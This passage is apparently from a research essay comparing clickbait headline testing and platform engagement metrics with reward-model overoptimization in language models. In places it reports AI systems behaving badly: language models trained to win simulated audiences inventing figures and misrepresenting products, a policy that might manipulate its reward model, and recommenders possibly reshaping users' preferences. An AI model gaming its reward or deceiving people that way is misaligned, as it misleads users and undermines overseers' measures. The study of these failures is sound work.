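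The winner of a test isn't always the most appealing headline, because clicks are noisy. Gligorić and colleagues note that in many pairs the better headline did only marginally better. If the real differences between headlines were about as large as the differences due to chance, the winner of a four-headline test would be, on average, 0.73 standard deviations better than the average headline, compared with 1.03 if there were no noise. Editors who disliked a result could also change the packages and run another test, which would add selection pressure.

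The biggest complication is that writers carry lessons from one story to the next, so the starting point moves. Suppose they learned enough that every new draft was as appealing as the last story's winner. Each of the four drafts would already be a best of 4, so the winner among them would be a best of 16. After k stories it would be a best of 4ᵏ, which is about k log 4 − 1 nats from the original drafts. Eight stories would reach 10 nats. A series of tests would then resemble reinforcement learning more than best-of-n.

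Real writers can't learn that much from a test, because most of what makes a headline win is specific to its story. In the earlier example, one round of two-headline tests raised the share of headlines with "I" or "my" from 50% to 53%. That is a shift of about 0.002 nats, while choosing the better of two headlines can produce a shift of up to 0.19 nats. The pressure on style over many stories therefore depends mainly on how much writers can reuse from one story to the next.

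### Why more data helps one proxy and not the other

A proxy's error has two parts:

proxy − gold = (proxy − labels) + (labels − gold).

The labels are the judgements or actions that the proxy estimates, such as raters' choices or readers' clicks. Estimation error is the difference between the proxy and the labels, and misspecification is the difference between the labels and gold.

| Setting | Source of the labels | Estimation error | Misspecification |
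|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments with a gold model | The gold model | Yes | None, by design |
| Headline test | Readers' clicks | Chance variation only | Yes |
| Language model trained on predicted clicks | Readers' clicks | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot trained on human comparisons | Raters' choices | Yes | Yes |

Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on the gold model's own labels, so more comparisons addressed the whole problem and reduced overoptimization. More clicks can't do this for headlines, which is the main difference between headlines and the measured curves. If testing starts to harm readers at some point, showing the headlines to more people won't move that point.

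Most of what click counts leave out concerns the people who don't click. On average, about 14 of every 1,000 showings of an Upworthy headline led to a click. People who didn't click saw only the headline. They would have learned the result from "Peace Talks Fail" but not from "You Won't Believe How The Peace Talks Ended." If both headlines got 14 clicks per 1,000 showings, an A/B test would rate them equal, no matter how long it ran.

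However, people's approval isn't the same as quality either. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. More judgements of the same kind would have kept rewarding the trick. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) lists both human biases and insufficient data among the reasons why reward models are wrong. So real preference training has a gap between approval and quality that Gao and colleagues' experiments leave out.

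The reply is right, but it doesn't show that clicks and approval are equally poor proxies. Raters choose between responses after reading them, while readers click before seeing the article. A survey of people who had finished the article would be closer to a rater's choice. The difference narrows when raters can't check what they are reading. Someone comparing two summaries of a long report they haven't read has to guess which is more accurate, much as a reader guesses from a headline what the article contains.

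Most experiments with human judges don't capture misspecification either. In Stiennon and colleagues' main experiment, the final judgments came from the same kind of comparison as the training labels, so a bias that the labellers shared would have gone unnoticed. Their ROUGE experiment is a better match for clicks, because more data wouldn't improve a fixed count of matching words. The summaries in that experiment still got better before they got worse. Sahoo and Shenk's run also used a fixed count as the proxy but showed only a decline, so a misspecified proxy can produce either pattern.

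### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial ones, by what breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Gao and colleagues apply the same categories to reward models.

Regressional failure is the mildest. A high score partly reflects noise, so a winner is usually worse than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In a headline test where real differences and chance differences are equally large, a headline that gets 10 clicks more than average should get only about 5 more in a repeat. For a reward model with independent, normally distributed noise, Gao and colleagues show that

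expected gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

The fraction can't be negative, so this kind of failure wastes effort without making the results worse. It is also the easiest to deal with, because anyone who knows the size of the noise can discount the scores.

Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches outputs unlike those in which people first observed the link between the proxy and the goal. *Embedded Agency* compares it to extrapolating beyond the data. More clicks might go with clearer accounts of more important news among ordinary newspaper headlines, but with bigger false promises about the article among headlines with the very highest click rates. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias found that clicks fall when headlines are too vague, so vagueness alone can't take headlines to this extreme.

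Answer length is a common example in language models. Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish rules that were always too simple from rules that were right until conditions changed. Sahoo and Shenk's run included a change of conditions, since extra length became much more harmful once answers were long enough to be cut off.

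Causal failure happens when someone changes something that accompanies the goal but doesn't produce it. Important news attracts clicks and also leaves readers better informed. But rewording a headline to get more clicks doesn't make the news more important, so the extra clicks aren't evidence of importance. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher changing pupils' grades. For reward models, Gao and colleagues suppose that informative answers tend to be long. A reward model may then learn to favour length, and training produces longer answers that contain no more information.

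A/B tests protect editors from part of this problem, because a fair test shows which headline causes more clicks, whereas a reward model learns whatever correlated with being preferred in past comparisons. But editors could still be wrong about what makes readers better informed.

Adversarial failure requires someone else with a different goal. Suppose a contributor who wants to advertise a company offers an editor several headlines and names the company only in the catchiest one. An editor who chooses by clicks will publish the advertisement. This is a minor problem for a newsroom that tests its own headlines, but a platform that ranks articles by clicks faces it with every publisher. The equivalent in language models is a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues considered the models they used in 2022 too weak to do this, so their curves don't include it.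 But publishers can easily work out what a platform rewards and write for it.

### How heavy is the tail of the error?

The frequency of very large errors partly determines whether selection merely wastes effort or does harm. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain why, using a measure that equals the goal plus an independent error. If a headline must score at least 3 on the measure, a good headline, worth 1, needs an error of at least 2, and a bad one, worth 0, needs an error of at least 3.

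If the errors follow an exponential distribution, those large enough to lift a headline over the threshold exceed the error needed by the same average amount, whether the headline is good or bad. Good and bad headlines above the threshold then have the same average score, so the score can no longer be used to tell them apart. If the errors follow a power law, the average excess grows with the error needed, which is larger for bad headlines. In one of the paper's examples, the excess averages two-thirds of the error needed, so above the threshold the good headline averages 4.33 and the bad one 5, and a higher score suggests a worse headline.

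As selection becomes stricter in this example, the average value of the goal rises, then falls sharply back to its level without selection. This resembles an overoptimization curve, except that Gao and colleagues' curves can fall below their starting level. With an independent error, selecting for high scores can't do worse than choosing at random.

Even mild selection can do harm. For such errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rough rule that keeping a smaller share of the candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. By this rule, keeping the best quarter, roughly what a four-headline test does, would require a correlation of at least 0.97, and keeping one in 25 would require more than 0.999. It's hard to believe that clicks track what readers learn that closely.

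But the rule assumes that the goal has an upper limit. In one calculation where the goal also had a power-law tail, thinner than the error's, the harm began only when selection was narrowed to about the best one in 4 million.

A measure can also correlate strongly with the goal overall but fail badly at its highest values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose taste drifts towards whatever they have already seen, and used a measure that underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. But the version that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539 on the goal. They present this as suggestive rather than compelling evidence about real recommendation systems.

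Nobody can say how heavy the error's tail is for headlines, because measuring the error requires measuring the goal. Click rates do have a long upper tail. Robertson and colleagues report that 99% of Upworthy's headlines had rates below 6%, while the highest reached nearly 15%. Much of this spread may come from differences between stories, but a headline test only chooses among headlines for the same story.

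There is more evidence about reward models. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward model's error is heavy-tailed, a policy can get an extremely high reward while staying very close to its starting point and becoming no more useful. It only has to produce a response with an enormous score very occasionally, which a KL penalty can't rule out. Mroueh and Nitsure similarly show in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the usual limit on the gain in reward, which grows with the square root of the KL divergence, holds if the rewards have light tails.

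Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. The larger one's scores on 16,000 chatbot responses were approximately normal. The researchers also searched for text with extreme scores. A policy that gave the best sequence they found in 1% of its responses would have moved about 13 nats from the original policy for a negligible gain in score. This points to light tails, although the distribution of scores isn't the same as that of errors.

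If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, strong optimization should raise the gold score. The score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so the errors were probably not independent of quality. The same is probably true of headlines, where a choice such as leaving out a story's outcome may attract clicks precisely because it leaves readers less informed.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens when the goal and the error are related. If both are normally distributed, with variances a and b and covariance c, each extra point on the measure changes the expected goal by about

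(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They focus on cases where the goal varies more than the error. The fraction is then always positive, so the goal keeps improving even as its correlation with the measure fades. But the error in clicks could well vary more than the goal. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so even without a heavy tail, each extra point on the measure lowers the goal by a quarter of a point from the start.

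In another of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest when the goal is lowest. Selection then drives the goal towards its minimum, and faster when the tail is lighter. How the error relates to the goal can therefore matter as much as how heavy the error's tail is.

### What is left of the three claims

The weak claim holds. Clicks and reward-model scores both become less reliable when people optimize for them, and all four kinds of failure can affect either one.

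The middle claim doesn't follow from the mechanism. Depending on how clicks relate to what readers learn, testing could improve headlines and then make them worse, make them worse from the start, or do no harm. Even if headlines followed the same curve as Gao and colleagues' language models, the cause would be different, because those models had no misspecification to exploit.

The strong claim fails as a general rule. More comparisons and larger reward models reduce estimation error, but a well-run headline test has hardly any estimation error to reduce. Misspecification, however, is also a problem in preference training, so a newsroom's attempt to replace clicks with something closer to what readers want could still be a useful precedent.

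## What changes when writers compete and readers learn?

Competition can improve articles while making their headlines more like clickbait. Readers may limit the damage by abandoning publishers that mislead them, but their tastes may also shift towards what they see, which would hide the damage. The standard overoptimization experiments train one policy against a fixed reward model, so they include neither rival writers nor changing readers.

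### Why clickbait and quality can rise together

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model a platform that recommends whatever gets the most engagement. Two or more creators each publish one item and decide how much to spend on its quality, q, and on gaming, g. Gaming means tricks such as clickbait, which increase engagement but make the item worse for users. In one version of the model,

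engagement = q + g,

user's benefit = q − g/t + α, and

creator's cost = q + γg.

Here t is the user's tolerance for gaming, α is the benefit of an item that took no effort, and γ is the cost of gaming. Since γ is less than 1, gaming always has a lower cost than quality.

The platform leaves out any item with a negative benefit, because the user would refuse it, and recommends the most engaging of the rest. A recommendation is worth 1 to a creator, so the creator's payoff is the probability of being recommended minus the item's cost.

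In equilibrium, no creator can gain by changing strategy alone. Creators start with gaming because it takes the least effort to raise engagement that way. Once the user's benefit has fallen to zero, more gaming would drive the user away unless the creator also adds quality. From then on, quality q and gaming g satisfy q = g/t − α, so each extra unit of gaming requires 1/t units of quality. If a creator always chose the same point on this line, a rival could win by going slightly further. Creators therefore choose among the points at random, and the items with more gaming also have more quality.

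The table shows some possible items when t = 1, α = 1 and gaming is free.

| Gaming | Quality | Engagement | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

If the platform recommended items at random, effort wouldn't improve a creator's chances, so everyone would publish the item in the first row and users would get a benefit of 1. Under engagement ranking, creators publish items like those in the other rows, and users get no benefit. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is always worse for users than random recommendations if α is positive and all users have the same tolerance, but either rule can be better when users' tolerances differ.

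Raising the cost of gaming can lower quality. No creator would spend more than 1, the value of a recommendation. When gaming is free, the full 1 can go to quality. If γ is 0.5, a creator who spends the full 1 can produce at most 4/3 units of gaming and 1/3 of a unit of quality. With two creators, the average quality of the recommended item falls from 0.67 to 0.14. But users are slightly better off, with an average benefit of 0.08 instead of 0, because some items now contain too little gaming to offset all of α.

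In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a single gold score falls as optimization continues. In the clickbait model, competition raises quality but lowers the user's benefit, so whether the outcome is worse depends on which of the two is treated as the gold score. The user's benefit can't fall below zero, because users can leave. Nothing similar limits how far a language model's gold score can fall when its reward model is frozen.

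In the model, users know an item's benefit before they accept it, but clickbait works by hiding that benefit from readers. The researchers suggest a different reading for clicks, in which users quit the platform if their benefit falls below zero.

### The evidence from Twitter

Immorlica and colleagues tested whether gaming and quality rise together, using a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users answered questions about tweets at the top of their feeds. They measured gaming by how angry the tweet's author seemed, on a scale from 0 to 4, and quality by the number of favourites. The correlation was 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological feeds. For non-political tweets it was only 0.05 and 0.004 respectively, and the latter was not statistically significant.

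The researchers suggest that the correlations are weak partly because people rate anger differently. A bigger problem is that favourites are a form of engagement. If anger attracts favourites, the correlation would be positive even if angry tweets were no better than others.

The survey came from an experiment that provides more evidence about whether users benefit. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that Twitter's engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets hostile to the other political side, and that users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. This fits the problem the model predicts with engagement ranking, but it doesn't show that the tweets' writers had put more effort into quality.

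### Does more competition mean more pressure?

In *Is Clickbait Destroying Our General Intelligence?*, the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2018) argues that mild competition can improve ideas while fierce competition makes them worse. He gives the example of scientific publishing. A little pressure to publish may lead scientists to do work that interests others, but under extreme pressure they spend their time on publishing and neglect real science. He also argues that magazines in the 1950s could sometimes present a complicated issue as complicated because "there weren't a hundred blogs saying otherwise and stealing their clicks".

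This is the middle claim, extended from headlines to public discussion as a whole. The best-of-n formula gives a rough idea of how much pressure a hundred rivals could add. Suppose 100 sites each test four headlines for the same story, and a news feed shows readers only the most clickable of the 400. If the headlines are independent, the pressure is

log 400 − 399/400 ≈ 5.0 nats,

compared with 0.64 nats for one site's test. Sites that copy one another would add less, since their headlines would be more alike.

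Yudkowsky presents the idea as a hypothesis and relies mostly on personal impressions, such as his sense that online discussion got worse between 2002 and 2017. Forum members who later reviewed the essay found it plausible and important but wanted systematic evidence.

A reply, *Clickbait might not be destroying our general Intelligence* (2018), offers another explanation. The population in the 1950s was within a factor of ten of today's, and people socialized about as much, so ideas may have faced similar competition. But an idea then had to appeal to a broad section of society, while today it can spread within a tiny group. In the reply's example, three ideas score (10, 0), (9, 9) and (0, 10) on two qualities, one of which is sanity. A shared audience that values both qualities would spread the second idea. Two separate audiences of equal size, each valuing a different quality, would spread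 the first and third. Average sanity would then fall from 9 to 5, even though selection is no stronger.

Immorlica and colleagues find a similar effect when users differ widely in their tolerance for gaming. A creator can realistically compete for only one group at a time, so investing heavily in quality is no longer worthwhile. In one case with N such groups and free gaming, users receive an average quality of at most 1/N, compared with 2/3 if the platform could rank by quality directly. Quality may therefore decline because the audience is divided, as well as because selection is stronger.

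### Training language models to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how learning to win over an audience affects language models' honesty. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to stay faithful to the source.

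For each source, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played 20 different people, who each explained their thoughts and picked a message. In one method, the researchers trained the model to imitate the message the majority picked. In the other, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts. They compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new sources per task. GPT-4o checked the sales pitches for misrepresentation, and the speeches and posts for numbers that weren't in the source.

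The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

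The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share with invented numbers nearly tripled, though that is only about 3 more posts in every 100. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the article said 78. Llama's posts became more accurate by this measure and also won more often, so winning an audience doesn't always require making things up.

The abstract links a 6.3% increase in sales to a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, which is within the variation between repeated checks.

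The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, instead of by biography, training still increased misrepresentation and populist language. But on average it didn't increase invented numbers in campaign speeches, and it slightly reduced encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts.

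Real people confirmed one of the gains in persuasion, preferring the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56%). They didn't go on to use the products, so the test couldn't show whether they would have regretted their choices.

The experiment contains little competition, despite the paper's title. Each model learned from choices between its own messages, and neither responded to a rival's strategy. The audience didn't learn either, and El and Zou note that real users might use outside knowledge to penalize fabrications. The experiment also compares models only before and after training, so it can't show whether honesty improved at first.

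### Readers who leave

When disappointed readers cancel subscriptions or stop trusting a site, its misleading headlines attract fewer clicks, so clicks become a better proxy. Gao and colleagues' idea of retraining the reward model during training is similar, except that readers update their judgements on their own.

Even a small loss of trust can outweigh a gain in clicks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader has a 95% chance of returning after each visit to a site, and so makes 20 visits on average. If clickbait raises clicks per visit by 10% but lowers the chance of returning to 94%, the average falls to 16.7 visits, and the site gets 8% fewer total clicks. A publisher could easily miss such a loss, because over many A/B tests every regular reader sees both winning and losing headlines, so the loss of trust affects both sides of each test equally.

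Distrust corrects only the mistakes that readers notice. Someone who sees a misleading headline and doesn't click may never find out that it was wrong. In a feed that mixes many publishers, readers may also forget which one misled them and come to distrust headlines in general. The publisher responsible then keeps the extra clicks, while its rivals lose readers' trust too.

### Readers who change

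In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that readers may change in a way that makes the problem worse. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021) quotes a passage in which he says that the way for an algorithm to maximize clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and links such algorithms to the resurgence of fascism.

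Predictability helps because a recommender has to guess what a user wants. If someone wants politics on half the days and sport on the rest, with no pattern, a system that can show only one topic a day will be right half the time. If that person starts wanting politics on 90% of days, the system can be right 90% of the time by always showing politics.

zdgroff, writing on an online forum, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this but doubted that current ones did. Changing people is difficult, and any benefit could be tiny compared with the benefit of showing them what they already like. Another participant offered a simpler explanation, that people click on extreme content and so the algorithm shows it to them. Users might still become more extreme, but as a side effect and not because predictable users bring in more clicks.

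A test proposed in one reply could separate the two explanations. Researchers would let the algorithm choose between an item that people are likely to click on and a less popular one that makes those who click on it more polarized. An algorithm that only maximizes the next click should choose the first. If the algorithm chose the second, that would suggest it had learned to give up clicks now for more predictable users later. Learning to do this requires training on longer-term results. A participant pointed out that Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning for notifications, which might create an incentive to make that trade.

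Outside researchers would struggle to run this test, because most large platforms keep their recommenders secret, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) warns that, even with access, it is hard to tell whether a system has learned about its users, the users have changed by themselves, or the system has taught them to behave differently. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) therefore proposes predicting before deployment how a system would change users, and comparing this with how they would have changed without it.

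The broader evidence is also incomplete. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) describe a loop in which engagement affects recommendations, recommendations affect beliefs, and beliefs affect engagement. They found studies supporting each link, but the effects were often small, and the studies measured such different things that nobody could combine their results into evidence for the whole loop. Small average effects could hide large effects on a few people or a gradual change over years.

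If Russell is right, asking readers whether they are satisfied wouldn't fully solve the problem, because recommendations may already have changed what satisfies them. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the policy couldn't affect the gold model, so the gold model's scores meant the same thing throughout.

### When clickbait is what the publisher wants

The comparison treats clicks as a stand-in for something better, but a publisher may simply want the revenue they bring. In Scott Alexander's poem *It's Bad On Purpose To Make You Click*, a reader who answers an outrageous article with a twelve-page rebuttal only raises its engagement figures. The poem's advice is to ignore such articles. It is satire and offers no evidence about publishers' motives, but it describes a case in which complaints reward the writer, so readers can penalize such articles only by ignoring them.

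For such a publisher, the gold score is revenue, so a headline that annoys readers but makes money is a success. This is a conflict of interest, so a better measure of what readers learn wouldn't help, because the publisher has no reason to use it. The conflict is likely to be stronger when the money comes from advertisers. In *Testifying at the Senate about A.I.-Selected Content on the Internet*, Wolfram makes this point about Google, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, whose users are not really their customers. By contrast, a newspaper that depends on subscriptions loses money directly when readers leave.

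In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that the problem goes beyond platforms' incentives. Platforms infer what people want from what they do, yet many people seem to regret the time they spend on them. A platform that sincerely wanted to make users happy could therefore still choose the wrong content. Selfish publishers can also misjudge their own interests. In one case that Immorlica and colleagues analyse, ranking by quality produces more engagement than ranking by engagement, because of how creators respond.

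AI developers sometimes face a similar conflict. If training makes answers worse in ways that customers notice, the developer has a commercial reason to fix them, so ordinary overoptimization is a failure by the developer's own standard. But a company might profit from a chatbot that flatters its users or helps a customer mislead other people. El and Zou point out that deceptive marketing and disinformation usually harm the public, while the organizations using the models may pay only if a court finds them liable.

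With Meta's ad-writing model, for example, advertisers choose the text and other people see it. Meta's researchers had good reason to reject versions of the model that wrote repetitive or irrelevant ads, because advertisers wouldn't want them. But a misleading ad that attracted clicks could benefit both Meta and the advertiser, at least until people stopped trusting the ads.

Developers can refuse some of this training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the campaign speeches as unsafe but accepted the sales pitches and social media posts.

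## What happened when platforms replaced clicks with other measures?

Facebook and YouTube both stopped relying on clicks alone more than ten years ago. The measures they added exposed some of the misleading headlines and titles that clicks had rewarded. But each measure missed something, and one Facebook introduced in 2018 gave publishers a reason to provoke arguments.

### Looking past the click

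Clickbait puzzled Facebook's engineers because users said in surveys that they hated teasing headlines but kept clicking on them. Naughton's *Why fake news will be hard to fix* quotes a New York Times Magazine article by Farhad Manjoo that describes the engineers wondering whether their data contained any sign that users disliked what they clicked on.

In August 2014, Facebook announced a first fix for clickbait in *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014). In a Facebook survey, people had said that 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read an article. But headlines that gave little away got many clicks, so Facebook placed them higher in the News Feed, its ranked list of posts, where more people saw them. Facebook started checking whether people spent time on an article or came straight back. It also compared clicks with likes and comments, since an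 article that many people open but few like or discuss may have disappointed them.

NZ Herald quotes Adam Mosseri, a Facebook vice president, describing the same pattern. People clicked more on titles that withheld information but spent less time reading the stories. Some liked a story before opening it, then came straight back and removed the like.

A quick return doesn't always mean disappointment, though. Digiday warned that the new measure could hurt publishers that deliver news efficiently, because a reader who finds the answer in ten seconds looks the same as one who feels cheated. Bait can also do well on time spent. The Awl's *Platform Patched* argues that Upworthy's headlines got people to click and the long YouTube videos on its pages kept them there. Upworthy was already promoting its own time measure, "attention minutes", which Pariser called "a truer measure of whether you're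 delivering something meaningful and valuable" (Nieman Lab, 2014). Digiday's *Scoreboard* describes how the site used attention minutes to answer critics of its headlines.

Two years later, Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016), in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, reported that the 2014 change had helped but that publishers were still using clickbait. This time Facebook looked at the wording of headlines. Staff labelled tens of thousands of headlines as clickbait if they withheld information needed to understand the article or exaggerated its contents. Software then found phrases that were common in those headlines but not in others, much as a spam filter does. Facebook ranked links lower in the feed if they came from sites that consistently used clickbait.

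In *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines*, Babu, Liu and Zhang (2017) announced that Facebook would also judge each post individually and would detect withheld information and exaggeration separately, because this worked better. For example, a headline claiming that ginger tea is the secret to everlasting youth exaggerates without withholding information, while one about what a woman saw under her couch cushions mainly withholds it.

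By using labels, Facebook replaced some misspecification with estimation error, which more labels could reduce. But phrases are still a matter of style, so a publisher could drop the familiar ones and still withhold the main point. Neither announcement gives the software's error rate or the amount of clickbait that remained.

### Why Upworthy lost its audience

Upworthy lost nearly half its visitors months before the August 2014 change. According to the company's figures in NPR's *Upworthy Was One of the Hottest Sites Ever* (2017), its monthly visitors fell from a peak of 87 million to 68 million in December 2013 and 49 million in January 2014. By November 2014 it had about 20 million.

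An earlier Facebook change fits the timing of Upworthy's traffic drop better. Kacholia and Ji (2013), in *Helping You Find More News to Talk About*, announced that the News Feed would favour "high quality" articles over memes, citing surveys of what users preferred. Stein, who worked at Upworthy, recalls in *No, Facebook does not just “show people what they want”* that the site's traffic halved overnight on 19 December 2013. The monthly figures are consistent with this. If traffic had stayed level until then and halved for the last 13 days, December's total would have been 79% of the peak month's 87 million, or about 69 million. This is only a rough check, because many people visit on more than one day.

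Other sites that depended on sharing declined at the same time. Digiday reports that between November and January, traffic fell by 51% at Upworthy, 47% at Elite Daily and 16% at HuffPost. That suggests a shared cause, but the cause might have been readers tiring of the style. Digiday's *Facebook withdrawal* reports that Facebook's share of traffic barely changed at sites like Upworthy and Elite Daily. If only Facebook's ranking had changed, that share should have fallen, unless visits from elsewhere also depended on stories people had first seen on Facebook.

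Upworthy's founders gave several explanations for the site's loss of traffic. In Benton's *Upworthy’s Traffic Is Still Headed Down. Blame Us, Not Facebook, Says Upworthy* (2014), Pariser blames the company's own choices for the continuing decline. Business Insider's *Facebook Changed How The News Feed Works* reports that the site had decided to run fewer stories that were merely uplifting. In 2017 Pariser told NPR that Facebook had wanted to promote its own content.

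Stein argues that Facebook's executives acted on their own view of what users needed, and points out that readers clicked on Upworthy's stories, stayed, shared them and came back. Stein has an obvious interest in defending the site, and Facebook did cite surveys. But if Stein is right, Upworthy did well on time spent, shares and return visits, so Facebook could not have used any of these measures to detect what the site's critics disliked.

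More than half of the decline had happened by January 2014, so Upworthy's fall is poor evidence that penalizing quick returns worked.

### The turn to comments and shares

In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking again. *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) describes the aim as connecting people more and having them consume less media in isolation. Internal documents quoted in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) show that Facebook was also motivated by a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017.

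Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions". Metz describes in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* how staff chose the weight of each interaction in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions were meaningful, and used experiments to predict how much more people would post if they received extra likes or comments. A like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare counted for 5, and a comment of about five words or more counted for 30. Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the people were to each other, multiplying it by 0.3 for strangers.

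Before that adjustment, 100 people arguing in the comments scored as much as 3,000 people pressing "like". An insult counted as much as a thank-you if it was long enough. Many survey respondents had put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a plain reshare was still worth five likes. The researcher Jenna Burrell told Metz that the survey didn't seem to have included any questions about the content of posts.

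Some early results were good. *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018) reports that use had dropped by roughly 50 million hours a day, which the company presented as a sign that its recent changes were working. In tests that August, comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to an internal memo, content shared by close connections was also more trustworthy and more meaningful to users. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had decreased.

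Publishers had adapted to Facebook's change. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the success of his own site's "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed for writing it, while articles about animals and self-care struggled. According to a Facebook memo from November 2018, links to BuzzFeed with more negative comments also got more clicks, and the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. One Polish political party estimated that the change had increased the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns.

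The Facebook case is closer to overoptimization than anything in the headline tests, because users' opinion of their feeds fell while some of the interactions Facebook was counting improved. The published documents don't include survey scores over time, so they can't show whether quality rose before it fell. Much of the evidence about publishers and parties is their own accounts, and BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. The cause is clearer, since comments were a misspecified measure of meaningful contact and publishers could see what produced them.

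Facebook fixed the measure one part at a time. It cut the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and then to zero in 2020. In spring 2020 it also stopped boosting civic and health posts for the comments and reshares they were likely to attract as people passed them on, after this change reduced false content in tests. Staff wanted to extend the change to other subjects. According to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was open to testing this but would not launch it if it meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions". Facebook was now treating the measure as a goal and judging fixes to it by whether they lowered it.

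### YouTube's move to watch time and surveys

By 2011, YouTube had found that clicks were a limited measure. Its 2021 account of its recommendations gives the example of someone who wants footage of a Wimbledon match but keeps opening videos of fans talking about it, adding a click with each disappointing video. In 2012, YouTube began using watch time alongside clicks, and views immediately fell by 20%.

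People also watch things they later regret. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people rate every video they watch, so a machine-learning model predicts the missing ratings. This model closely resembles a reward model. YouTube checks its predictions against ratings kept out of the training data. If YouTube keeps collecting ratings, it can also catch the model's mistakes on new kinds of video.

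Predicting viewers' satisfaction more accurately doesn't solve every problem. As YouTube points out, someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube therefore also has people judge whether a video delivers on its promise and whether the speaker has the right expertise, and trains a model to predict their judgments.

In 2015, three years after adding watch time to its recommendation system, YouTube noticed sensational tabloid videos on its homepages and started to demote them. Watch time then rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving such videos alone. If that figure is right, the system had been recommending videos that reduced total watch time, which it was partly designed to increase. The videos might have held people's attention but made them less likely to return, although YouTube doesn't say whether that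 was the reason.

A current YouTube help page names long-term viewer satisfaction as a goal of the site's recommendations and lists survey responses among the signals. But YouTube uses watch time to judge titles and thumbnails. According to its *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, creators can test up to three versions for up to two weeks, after which everyone sees the winner. YouTube prefers watch time to click-through rate because a good title also helps people avoid videos that aren't right for them.

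PPC Land's *YouTube expands A/B testing to include titles alongside thumbnails* describes the measure as watch time per impression, meaning per showing of the title. Clicks therefore still matter:

watch time per impression = click-through rate × average watch time per click.

Suppose an accurate title attracts 40 interested viewers per 1,000 showings, and a misleading one attracts the same 40 plus 60 more who leave after ten seconds.

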